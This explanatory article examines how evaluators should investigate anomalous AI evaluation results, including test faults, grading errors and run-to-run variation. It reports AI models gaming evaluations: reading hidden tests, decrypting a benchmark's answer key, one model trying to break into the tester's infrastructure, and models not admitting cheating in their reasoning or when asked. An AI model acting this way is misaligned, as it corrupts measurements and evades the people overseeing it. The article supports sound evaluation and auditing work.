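# When a single anomalous AI evaluation result should trigger a wider audit

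## What an anomalous result can mean

An AI evaluation is a set of tests that measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers evaluate their own systems, and government institutes and independent testers also run evaluations. Most results resemble earlier ones. A result is anomalous when the evaluator did not expect it from earlier results, such as when a system fails a kind of request it has handled many times, or does something during a test that nobody was looking for.

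Whoever finds an anomalous result has to decide how far to investigate. Reading a single record and moving on takes little effort. A wider audit extends the investigation beyond the failing test to other attempts, inputs, models, test environments or past records. It takes staff time and computing power and may find nothing. The right choice depends a good deal on what caused the result, which is rarely clear from one result alone.

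### How an evaluation works

Many of the systems under test are agents, which are language models that repeatedly call tools such as a database search, read the results and choose the next step. To test an agent, an evaluator writes test cases, each with a starting situation and a criterion for success. The harness, the software and environment around the model during the test, provides the agent's instructions and tools. A run is one attempt at one test case. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, then marks the run as passed or failed. The transcript is the full record of the run: the instructions, the model's reasoning and messages, its tool calls and the tools' output.

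Terminology varies between organisations. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a test case a "task" and a run a "trial". It also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. For example, an agent may tell a customer that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Anthropic recommends running each test case several times because an agent can give different outputs for the same input.

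Evaluators usually publish the share of runs that passed. This pass rate is useful for comparing systems, but it omits nearly everything in the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed 6,390 transcripts in which nine models each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. One model had refused to engage in about 30% of its runs, sending variants of the same apology hundreds of times. Those runs counted as ordinary failures, so readers could not tell from the pass rate whether the model had refused the tasks or was unable to do them.

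Failures that would do very different damage can also get the same score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) notes that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. A pass can mislead too. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline customer-service run that received full marks even though the agent told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), by the Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman, describes developers who see a composite score move by a few points and "have no idea why it changed".

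### A running example

Suppose a company tests a customer-service agent that can look up and change customer accounts and answer questions about them. The evaluator writes 100 different test cases and runs each once. The agent behaves correctly in 99 runs, but in the other it tells the person in the chat another customer's address and order history.

The score is 99%, exactly what it would be if the agent had forgotten to apply a discount.

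The example is invented, but researchers test for similar failures. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a benchmark of business tasks, measures how often customer-facing agents refuse requests for sensitive information. Adding explicit confidentiality rules to the agent's instructions made it refuse more of these requests but complete fewer of its ordinary tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for breaches of rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, in transcripts from τ-bench, a public benchmark in which a second model plays the customer. Severe breaches were rare among the best models. Rabanser and colleagues still kept safety out of their overall reliability score, reasoning that an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

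### Four explanations

The disclosure may be chance variation. In that case, nothing about the input was special, and the agent would have picked the right account on nearly every run of this test case, but this time an unlikely series of choices led it to the wrong one. The error still matters because an unlikely event will happen again if enough customers call.

The test may be faulty. For example, the test database might give two customers the same account number, or the grader might mistake a customer's own second address for someone else's. Such errors are common enough that evaluators should expect them. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline test cases because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, and 95% after staff repaired the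 grading and switched to a less restrictive harness. Because the two changes were made together, the gain cannot be attributed to the repairs alone. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports verified flaws in several widely used benchmarks, some of which random manual reading would probably have missed. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide from several government and independent testers, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) separate questions about the environment from questions about the AI system. They advise that in capability tests the environment may need attention first, because its faults distort the measurement of everything else.

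A third possibility is a local weakness that appears only on a particular kind of input. For example, the agent might handle accounts correctly except when two customers share a name and postcode. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* by adding to τ-bench's retail test a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person in the chat. When the lookup tool returned the second customer first, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. A lookup that asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if it matched kept task completion close to what it was without the second customer.

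The failure may instead be the first sign of a systemic defect, a fault that will recur because many inputs, runs, models or test environments share its cause. For example, the agent might never check whom it is talking to and just read out the first account the search returns, which happened to be the right one in 99 test cases.

The four explanations lead to different expectations, at least in clean cases.

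| Cause | Same test case, run again | Similar inputs | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | Passes nearly every time | Scattered failures with nothing in common | Scattered failures, at each model's own rate |
| Faulty test | Fails whenever the run reaches the fault | Fail if they use the faulty part of the test | Fail as well, strong models included |
| Local weakness | Fails often | Fail only if they share the troublesome feature | May pass or fail |
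| Systemic defect | May pass or fail, since the shared cause need not show every time | Fail across inputs that look unrelated | Fail where they share the cause, such as a tool or a training method |

A clean rerun does not rule out a defect. If the order of the search results changes from run to run, an agent that always trusts the first result will pass most reruns even though it is still defective. A low rate of bad behaviour on one set of tasks is also a poor guide to the rate on others. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large suite of tasks. On one task in another suite, it cheated in every run METR generated. An evaluator who had only the first suite could easily have dismissed the occasional cheating run as noise.

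Repeated failure is ambiguous too. Anthropic treats a pass rate of zero over many runs as most often a sign of a broken test case, at least with the strongest models. But a test can be broken for one agent and sound for another. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found such a grading error in published results on τ-bench's airline test, which compared two agent designs using the same nine models. The general-purpose design trailed the purpose-built one by 13 points on the test cases that touched the database, and was behind with eight of the nine models. The grader had run on only 51% of the general-purpose agent's runs, because the agent tended to end conversations in a way that did not trigger grading, and the harness had recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded those runs under the benchmark's own rule, the two designs tied. Testing more models without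 fixing the grading would only have strengthened the mistaken conclusion that the general-purpose design was worse.

A defect can be local across inputs and systemic across models, so "systemic" needs a qualifier. The problem of two customers with the same name affects a narrow range of inputs, but many models have it. In related tasks, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to cancel a reservation when two reservations matched the name. When the search showed one reservation but stated that there were two, 23 of 36 earlier agents cancelled the visible one in more than half of their runs, while the newest Claude and GPT models never did. When the search showed one reservation and nothing indicated a second, the newest models also cancelled it in over 90% of runs. Part of the fault therefore lay with the older models and part with a tool that didn't reveal the ambiguity, and different people would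 have to fix each.

### Existence and rate

Saying that an agent can disclose another customer's record means only that the failure can happen, whereas saying that it does so in 1% of conversations is a claim about how often it happens. The failure rate is the share of runs, over a stated set of inputs, in which the system fails. The number has no clear meaning unless those inputs are stated.

One successful run can prove that an agent is able to solve a hard problem. For some purposes, such as judging whether a model could break into a network, that is what the evaluator needs to know. The run has to be valid, though. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents got the right answer by finding the benchmark's answers online. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses AI tools to search transcripts for cheating in its own evaluations, according to its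 note *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

Failure does not mirror this. One valid disclosure proves that the agent can disclose a record. It does not prove that the agent is unable to protect one, and it says very little about how often the agent will fail. Evaluators have two standard measures that pull these questions apart. If an agent succeeds on a test case with probability p on each independent run, then over k runs

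- the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which evaluators call pass@k;
- the chance that every run succeeds is p^k, which they call pass^k.

If an agent has a 75% chance of succeeding on each run, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds (pass@3) is about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is about 42%. With ten runs of the same agent, the figures are nearly 100% and about 6%. Anthropic recommends pass^k for customer-facing agents, because users expect them to work every time.

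In the running example, the evaluator ran each test case only once, so the failure could have come from either of two kinds of agent. One discloses a record every time it meets a particular test case and never on the other 99. The other has a 1% chance of disclosing a record on every test case. Both average one failure per pass through the evaluation, so they have the same average accuracy. As Rabanser and colleagues note, that figure can't show whether the failures always come on the same few tasks or could come on any of them. The company would want to know which it has, because it could protect customers from the first agent by fixing one kind of input, whereas the second could fail any customer. The second agent would also get through the whole evaluation without a disclosure about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), so a clean repeat would not show that it is safe.

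### Where an audit can widen

The simplest extension is to rerun the failing test case several times to see how often the model discloses the record again. The evaluator can then try similar inputs, with customers who share a name, a postcode, both or neither. Another option is to test other models with the same tools. If they also disclose the record, the cause is more likely to be the tools, the instructions or the test itself. The evaluator can also keep the same model and change the test environment, for instance by substituting a lookup that lists every matching customer.

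An evaluator can search past records without running new tests, as Anthropic did with its old test records in 2026. In the running example, the obvious place to begin is the 99 transcripts that passed. If the agent skipped the identity check in most of those too, the evaluator has found a systemic defect that the passing results hid. Finally, the evaluator can check systems already in use, where real customers may have met the same fault. US road-safety regulators did this when they investigated Waymo's driverless cars after a report that one had driven around a stopped school bus.

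METR's staff began their search for cheating by reading the runs with suspiciously high scores on one suite. In the three groups of tasks where they found cheating, they then read every run, whatever its score, and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores. On the other suite, where scores could not stand out in this way, they used a second model to flag suspicious transcripts for human review. They also saw similar behaviour in models from more than one developer. When METR compared the two search methods on the same runs, each found cheating that the other had missed, and METR warned that its totals might be well below the true number.

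## Telling a faulty test from a faulty model

Before rerunning a failed test or looking for the same failure elsewhere, an evaluator needs to know whether the test was sound, because rerunning a broken test only produces more misleading results. Test faults also get recorded as facts about models. *EnvOS* (2026), a paper on testing agents that operate a computer, lists 11 defects in its own test procedure. Seven had already produced results that included a verdict on a model.

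*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two properties that a sound test needs. The first is task validity, which means that an agent can succeed only by using the ability the test is meant to measure. Impossible tasks and shortcuts undermine it. The second is outcome validity, which means that an agent that passes has actually succeeded, and careless grading undermines it.

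When a single result looks odd, the evaluator can check, in order, whether the task was solvable, whether the environment matched its description, whether the grader marked correctly, whether the answer had leaked, and whether the model took a forbidden shortcut. The order matters because later checks depend on earlier ones. A grader's mark means little if the task was impossible, and the evaluator can't call a shortcut forbidden without knowing what the instructions and environment allowed.

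### A solvable task

A working solution is the best evidence that a task is solvable. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution, a known answer that passes all the graders, for every test case, because this also tests the graders. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, two people independently completed each task, and the developers removed any that remained infeasible or ambiguous.

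When a task is unsolvable, the transcript often shows the agent following its instructions and then failing on a requirement the instructions didn't mention. In Anthropic's example from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, the instructions could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place.

OpenAI found this kind of fault on a large scale. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI advised developers to move from SWE-bench Verified to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later it withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then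 investigated each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own views before seeing the automated analysis.

The researcher and AI agents judged 200 of the 286 filtered tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests required details of the code that the instructions had not specified. Some instructions left out a requirement or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. Both reviews covered only the filtered tasks, so neither could find a fault that the filter had missed.

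OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the code because neighbouring files often resolve apparent ambiguities in the instructions. This suggests that an unclear instruction should count as a test fault only if a competent reader could not have resolved it from the material available to the agent being tested.

In the running example, suppose the test database gave two customers the same account number and the person in the chat offered no other details. No agent could have identified the right record, but the agent could still have declined to read one out. The company would therefore learn something about the agent from the disclosure, even though the test case was broken.

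### The environment

Evidence of a faulty test environment is mostly in the tools' output, such as errors about a missing software package, a dead link or a refused connection. An agent may hit an error and recover, so an error message does not show that the environment caused the failure. The reviewers in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* therefore scored each suspected fault from 0 to 3. A score of 1 means the signs are ambiguous, 2 means a clear fault that does not appear to affect the result, and 3 means a clear fault that changes whether runs pass.

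Some configuration faults produce no error. While going through its old records, CAISI noticed that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it offline. CAISI's own transcripts would not have looked wrong. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, staff learned of the difference from transcripts that the other evaluators had posted, since the benchmark's documentation stated no clear preference.

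An unsuitable harness can also go unnoticed. Nicholas Carlini, an outsider, discovered the jump in Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score when he tried a different harness. The benchmark's developers spent three days confirming his results, as they recount in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

### The grader

To check a score, the evaluator compares it with what the agent produced and asks whether a knowledgeable person would have given the same score. Anthropic describes a run in which Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

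Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records three repairs to GraphWalks, a test in which a model traces connections through a very large network. The suggested scoring gave zero to a model that correctly returned an empty list when no points in the network matched. In 24 of the shorter problems, the answer key included a point that the instructions told the model to leave out. The third problem looked like a marking error but came from the wording of one type of question, which did not make clear whether the model should return only points exactly N steps away or all points up to N steps away. Different models read it differently.

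A developer that repairs a test used to evaluate its own model has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic published the old and new versions of the scoring rule and the reworded question, so outsiders can judge those two changes.

Graders can also accept wrong answers. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route, but its grader checks only the waypoints and would accept a driving route. An evaluator who examines only failures will miss this kind of error. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) instructs its AI auditor to look for faults behind passes as well as failures, but not to report a fault when the task was fair and the agent just wrote bad code.

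### Leaked answers

An answer has leaked if the agent can get it without doing the work. The clearest sign in a transcript is a tool output that contains the solution shortly before the agent submits it. A correct answer with no work shown is weaker evidence of a leak, because the model may have learned the answer in training or may just be good at the task.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes such a case. The task was to search for a fixed sequence of comparisons, called a sorting network, that puts any list of 16 items in order with as few comparisons as possible. The task's metadata listed a known optimum of 60 comparisons, and that design was publicly documented. The agent wrote out the documented design and received full marks on a task meant to test search. The paper recommends testing with a new problem whose best answer is not public.

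In the running example, a leak would cast doubt on the 99 passes. If the agent's instructions had included the right customer's account number each time, it could have passed all 99 without identifying the customer itself.

### Forbidden shortcuts

Evaluators define cheating in different ways. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, an overview of CAISI's work, Hamin and Edelman count as cheating any solution that exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it was built. CAISI's *Background* to the work explains that this definition depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts actions that fall outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly prohibit.

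To tell whether the test or the model is at fault in a particular run, the evaluator has to compare the agent's action with the exact wording of its instructions. If the agent took a shortcut, the score is invalid whether or not a rule prohibited it, but only breaking a rule is evidence that the model disregards instructions.

When CAISI reread its instructions to models, it found some too permissive and others too strict. It had not told models that they couldn't look up published solutions to hacking puzzles. On another benchmark, it had prohibited looking up "any additional information" about a software vulnerability, although its staff thought it reasonable for a model to download and study the program's source code. A reviewer who applied that rule literally would have flagged legitimate work as cheating.

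### CAISI's search of its own logs

CAISI had too many old transcripts for people to read, so it built the AI reviewer described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Three models independently read each transcript, along with its original score, information about the intended solution, and a rubric. The rubric listed the kinds of cheating known to be possible on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It also had an "other" category for anything unforeseen and a separate flag for cheating that had led directly to a successful solution. Each model's output included its reasoning, the relevant message numbers, and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

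Staff deliberately made early versions of the rubric too broad, for example by flagging every internet search. People then read the flagged transcripts and refined the rubric. Disagreements among the three reviewers were useful because they often exposed an unclear rule. CAISI found that false alarms fell when the reviewers knew the intended solution, and fell again when it replaced the task instructions with clearer ones.

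People checked every successful case before CAISI published its findings in late 2025. This check removed false alarms but could not recover cases the reviewers had missed, so the shares below are lower bounds.

| Benchmark | Unintended solution | Share of transcripts solved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Finding the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Reading a later version of the code | 0.1% |
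| SWE-bench Verified | Passing the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacking a vulnerable server) | Causing the required effect without using the specified vulnerability | 4.8% |

Comparing results across models can help show whether the test or the model is at fault. On CVE-Bench, several models from two developers got past the same few tasks in unintended ways, which suggests that those tasks have loopholes. On SWE-bench Verified, all five solutions that passed the tests without a real repair came from OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the five models that CAISI checked. That looks more like a tendency of o4-mini, although five cases in 498 tasks is weak evidence and CAISI warns against reading its counts as absolute claims about any model.

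Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and some guessed in most of their runs. None of the guesses were right, so they did not affect the scores.

Rates this low explain why CAISI needed automated help. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* calculates how many transcripts an evaluator must read without finding a fault to be reasonably sure that it affects fewer than 5% of them. If a fault affects 5% of transcripts and a human reader recognises it 80% of the time, each transcript has a 4% chance of revealing it (0.05 × 0.8). The chance of reading 75 transcripts without detecting it is then about 5% (0.96 to the power of 75). An AI scanner that recognises the fault only half the time needs to read about 120. By the same arithmetic, a human reader would need to read more than 3,700 transcripts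 to rule out a fault at the 0.1% rate in the table.

### An unsolvable task that exposed real behaviour

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines attempts to cheat rather than successes. A monitoring model read the transcripts of cybersecurity tests and labelled whole runs and individual actions. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had already identified to estimate how much it missed.

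All five models tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart of 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These too are lower bounds. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated a score it has reported. The rates therefore describe how the models behave but have little bearing on whether AISI's published scores are right.

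The analysis also shows that the record of what an agent did is better evidence than the agent's account of why. When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious, they did not consistently admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more informative. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases the reasoning gave no sign of an unauthorised action.

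One AISI case involved both a faulty test and alarming behaviour by the model. An accidental misconfiguration had made a task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked nothing, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. AISI presents the incident as a stand-out example and does not say that it prompted the wider analysis.

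The run could not measure hacking ability, since every model would have failed the task. But an evaluator who deleted it because of the misconfiguration would have lost the most serious finding. Researchers sometimes build impossible tests on purpose, to see what a model does when it cannot succeed honestly. CAISI describes work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who made unsolvable versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases. Such tests are a poor guide to how often a model would cheat on a task it could solve.

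### A new fault that barely moved the score

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.81% on it, with one agent delegating research to several others. Anthropic later ran an improved cheating detector, which flagged 11 questions the agents had answered in unintended ways.

In two of the 11 cases, the model began to suspect after hundreds of failed searches that the question came from a test. It worked out which test, found the encrypted answer key online and decrypted it. In one case it confirmed the answer with an ordinary web search, and in the other it submitted the answer directly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that Anthropic had never seen a model do this before.

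Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The model got eight of them right again. Losing the other three out of 1,266 lowered the score by 0.24 points, to 86.57%.

The size of the correction depended on how Anthropic treated the flagged runs. With a single agent, the detector flagged three more questions, and Anthropic marked all three wrong without rerunning them. If it had done the same with the other 11 questions, the main score would have dropped to about 85.9%. Rerunning is fairer, because a model that took a shortcut may also have been able to find the answer properly, but it depends on blocking every leak first. The choice hardly mattered here, since the multi-agent score stayed more than two points ahead of the single-agent score either way.

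The behaviour was more widespread than the correction suggests. On 16 other questions the model tried the same strategy and failed for technical reasons, such as a file format that its tools could not read. The Decoder reports that in four cases the model searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable answer. Anthropic regards the 18 attempts as a reproducible pattern but not as a failure of alignment, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. It acknowledges that they raise concerns about how far a model might go to complete a task.

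An evaluator who relied on the change in score would not have investigated, because the score changed by only 0.24 points. An entirely new fault may barely change the score, so evaluators need to judge the novelty of a behaviour separately from its effect on the score.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

In other evaluations, the result depends almost entirely on how anomalous runs are treated. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some runs, the model found ways to see hidden tests or hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon under three rules for treating runs with cheating.

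| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. An estimate of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of every model METR had measured.

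Each rule rests on an assumption that METR cannot confirm from the transcripts. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success assumes that finding the shortcut demonstrates the skill under test. Discarding it assumes that the remaining tasks are a fair sample, and here they were not, because discarding left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR already had few long tasks, with only five of its 228 taking a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

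METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the cheating rate partly reflects the test. It judged GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend across models, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems and could not fully automate AI research.

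## Rerunning a test on a model that varies from run to run

If the test looks sound, the natural next step is to rerun the failing case. The result can be hard to interpret because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. If the agent behaves correctly on the rerun, the failure may be rare, or something other than the model may have changed between runs.

### Where the variation comes from

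Most of the variation between runs is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising the temperature setting makes unlikely tokens come up more often. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which evaluators call greedy decoding. The random picks come from a random number generator, and a tester can repeat them by starting the generator from the same number, called the seed.

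A model's output often varies between runs even at temperature zero, which in theory should make it the same every time. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend slightly on the order of the additions. That order depends on the type and number of processors and on the batch size, which is how many requests the server handles together. These tiny differences can change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers to the same question. In one run, the word "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, they had 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model chose "have" and the two answers diverged from there.

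Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With the 16-bit number format that many evaluators use, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across those combinations. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy did not vary. The two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same competition, since a shorter answer has fewer points where two possible next tokens are almost equally likely.

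People who use a model through a commercial service cannot control the batch size. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Thinking Machines Lab argues that nearly all hosted models are non-deterministic mainly because the load on servers, and therefore the batch size, varies.

Some of a model's choices are more likely to change between runs than others. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how far token probabilities moved when the same question shared a processor with different requests. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The measurements come from general-knowledge questions, but they suggest that an agent undecided between asking for identification and reading out a record could do either, depending on how busy the server is. An agent almost certain to ask would be much less affected.

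An agent's tools and the web pages it visits can change too. In 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, the test environment shut down the target machine after 24 hours, and the model looked for it elsewhere. A run that finished sooner would not have faced this. In another, four runs attacked the same company, and the model found user accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind, so one run may have changed the conditions for the next.

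The model may also have changed between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers sometimes put a new version behind the same model name without announcing it. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer to help users notice changes to its systems, but promises only that outputs will be mostly consistent. If the grader is a language model, it can also mark the same output differently on different occasions.

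### What to record

A tester who has saved only the question and the answer cannot tell what changed between two runs. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), a study of how consistently models refuse harmful requests, lists most of the settings another tester would need to repeat its tests, including software versions. Testing an agent requires further records because the agent uses tools.

| Source of variation | What to record |
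|---|---|
| Random sampling | Temperature, seed, any limits on which tokens the software may pick, maximum output length |
| Arithmetic and batching | Type and number of processors, number format, batch size, software versions, any settings that enforce determinism |
| Model updates | Exact model version, date, the provider's fingerprint if there is one |
| Instructions | System prompt and the template that formats the conversation |
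| Tools and web pages | State of the environment at the start, every tool output, time limits |
| Grader | Model and version, temperature, prompt, rule for reading a label from its output |

Some of these details are unavailable with a commercial service, but the tester can still save the date, the model version and the full transcript. Doing the reruns close together also makes it less likely that the model will be updated between them.

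### How often a refusal changes

Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two public collections and gave them to four models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. The models are small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Each model responded to every request under 20 configurations (five seeds at each of four temperatures), giving 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

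Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 configurations. Some labels changed even when Larsen held the temperature at zero and varied only the seed.

| Model | Requests whose label changed, temperature 0 (5 runs) | Temperature 1 (5 runs) | All 20 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
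| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

A single odd label among 20 puts a request in the last column, and many of the changes were mild. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, so in more than half of the unstable requests the model never fully complied. The instability was also concentrated in certain subjects. Of 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89% were highly unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed), compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. These categories are rough because Larsen sorted the requests by keyword.

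Part of the variation at temperature zero came from the grader. Larsen checked this by looking only at requests for which a model gave five identical answers, so any difference in labels had to come from inconsistent grading. The labels differed for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama and for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature zero were therefore grading noise. The number may well be higher, since the check leaves out any request where the answers differed by even one character. Larsen had left the grader at its default temperature of 1, which probably made it less consistent. Larsen could not run the check on the other two models.

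Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, and ten or more before a decision to deploy a model. These numbers are based on how often a small sample gives the same label as the majority of all the runs. For Llama, a single answer matched the majority 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. But the majority label is a poor target for investigating a rare failure. Three samples may be enough to establish what a model usually does, but they are far too few to rule out rare behavior. If a model complies with a dangerous request in 2 of 20 runs, its majority label is "refusal", so a single refusal counts as a correct measurement even though the model complies 10% of the time.

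The study has other limits. Larger models may be more or less stable than these four. The requests were direct, with no attempt to trick the model, and each was a single message, whereas an agent makes many choices in a row. No person checked the labels, and when Larsen had a second grader model label the answers from Llama and Qwen 2.5, the two graders disagreed on about 11% of them. The percentages are still good evidence that one refusal is weak grounds for assuming the model will refuse again, but they can't be used to estimate how often a customer-service agent would change its behaviour.

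### Fixed settings or varied ones

Some evaluators try to remove this variation, but Joshi and colleagues argue that doing so hides rare failures. A model can produce many outputs, each with its own probability, and a deterministic test covers only one of them. Suppose the customer-service agent has a 1% chance of disclosing a record in each conversation at the temperature customers use. At temperature zero, it might never disclose one. The company could repeat that test for a year without a failure and still see about 100 disclosures in 10,000 real conversations.

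Joshi and colleagues support the wider argument with experiments on reasoning problems, comparing one greedy answer with up to 32 random samples. In many cases where the greedy answer was wrong, at least one sample was right. This comparison favours sampling, because a model with 32 attempts needs to succeed only once, but it does show that a single deterministic run can badly misrepresent what a model can do. The same reasoning applies to harmful outputs.

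The case for determinism is strongest after a failure, because an engineer who can reproduce the disclosure exactly can change one thing at a time and see what stops it. Joshi and colleagues accept this, and describe strict determinism as extremely valuable for debugging, checking that an update has not broken anything, and some scientific audits.

A tester who controls the software that runs the model can try hundreds of random seeds and replay any that produce a failure. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a program that can reproduce a random sample from its seed, even at temperatures above zero. Determinism slows the program by about 34% on average, compared with 62% for an earlier version by Thinking Machines Lab.

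If the company rewrites the agent's instructions and the failing seed now passes, the rewrite may not have fixed the problem. Changing the instructions changes the token probabilities, so the same seed can lead to an entirely different conversation. To test a repair, the company needs many new seeds. Yuan and colleagues give similar advice for measuring accuracy. They prefer several runs at a temperature above zero, with the spread reported, and recommend 32-bit arithmetic when only a single greedy run is feasible.

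### What clean reruns can rule out

Suppose the agent fails a test case with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in k runs is then (1 − p)^k, by the same reasoning as for pass^k.

If the agent fails the disclosure test 5% of the time, ten reruns have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of all being clean. A company that closes the case after ten clean reruns would therefore clear this agent more often than not.

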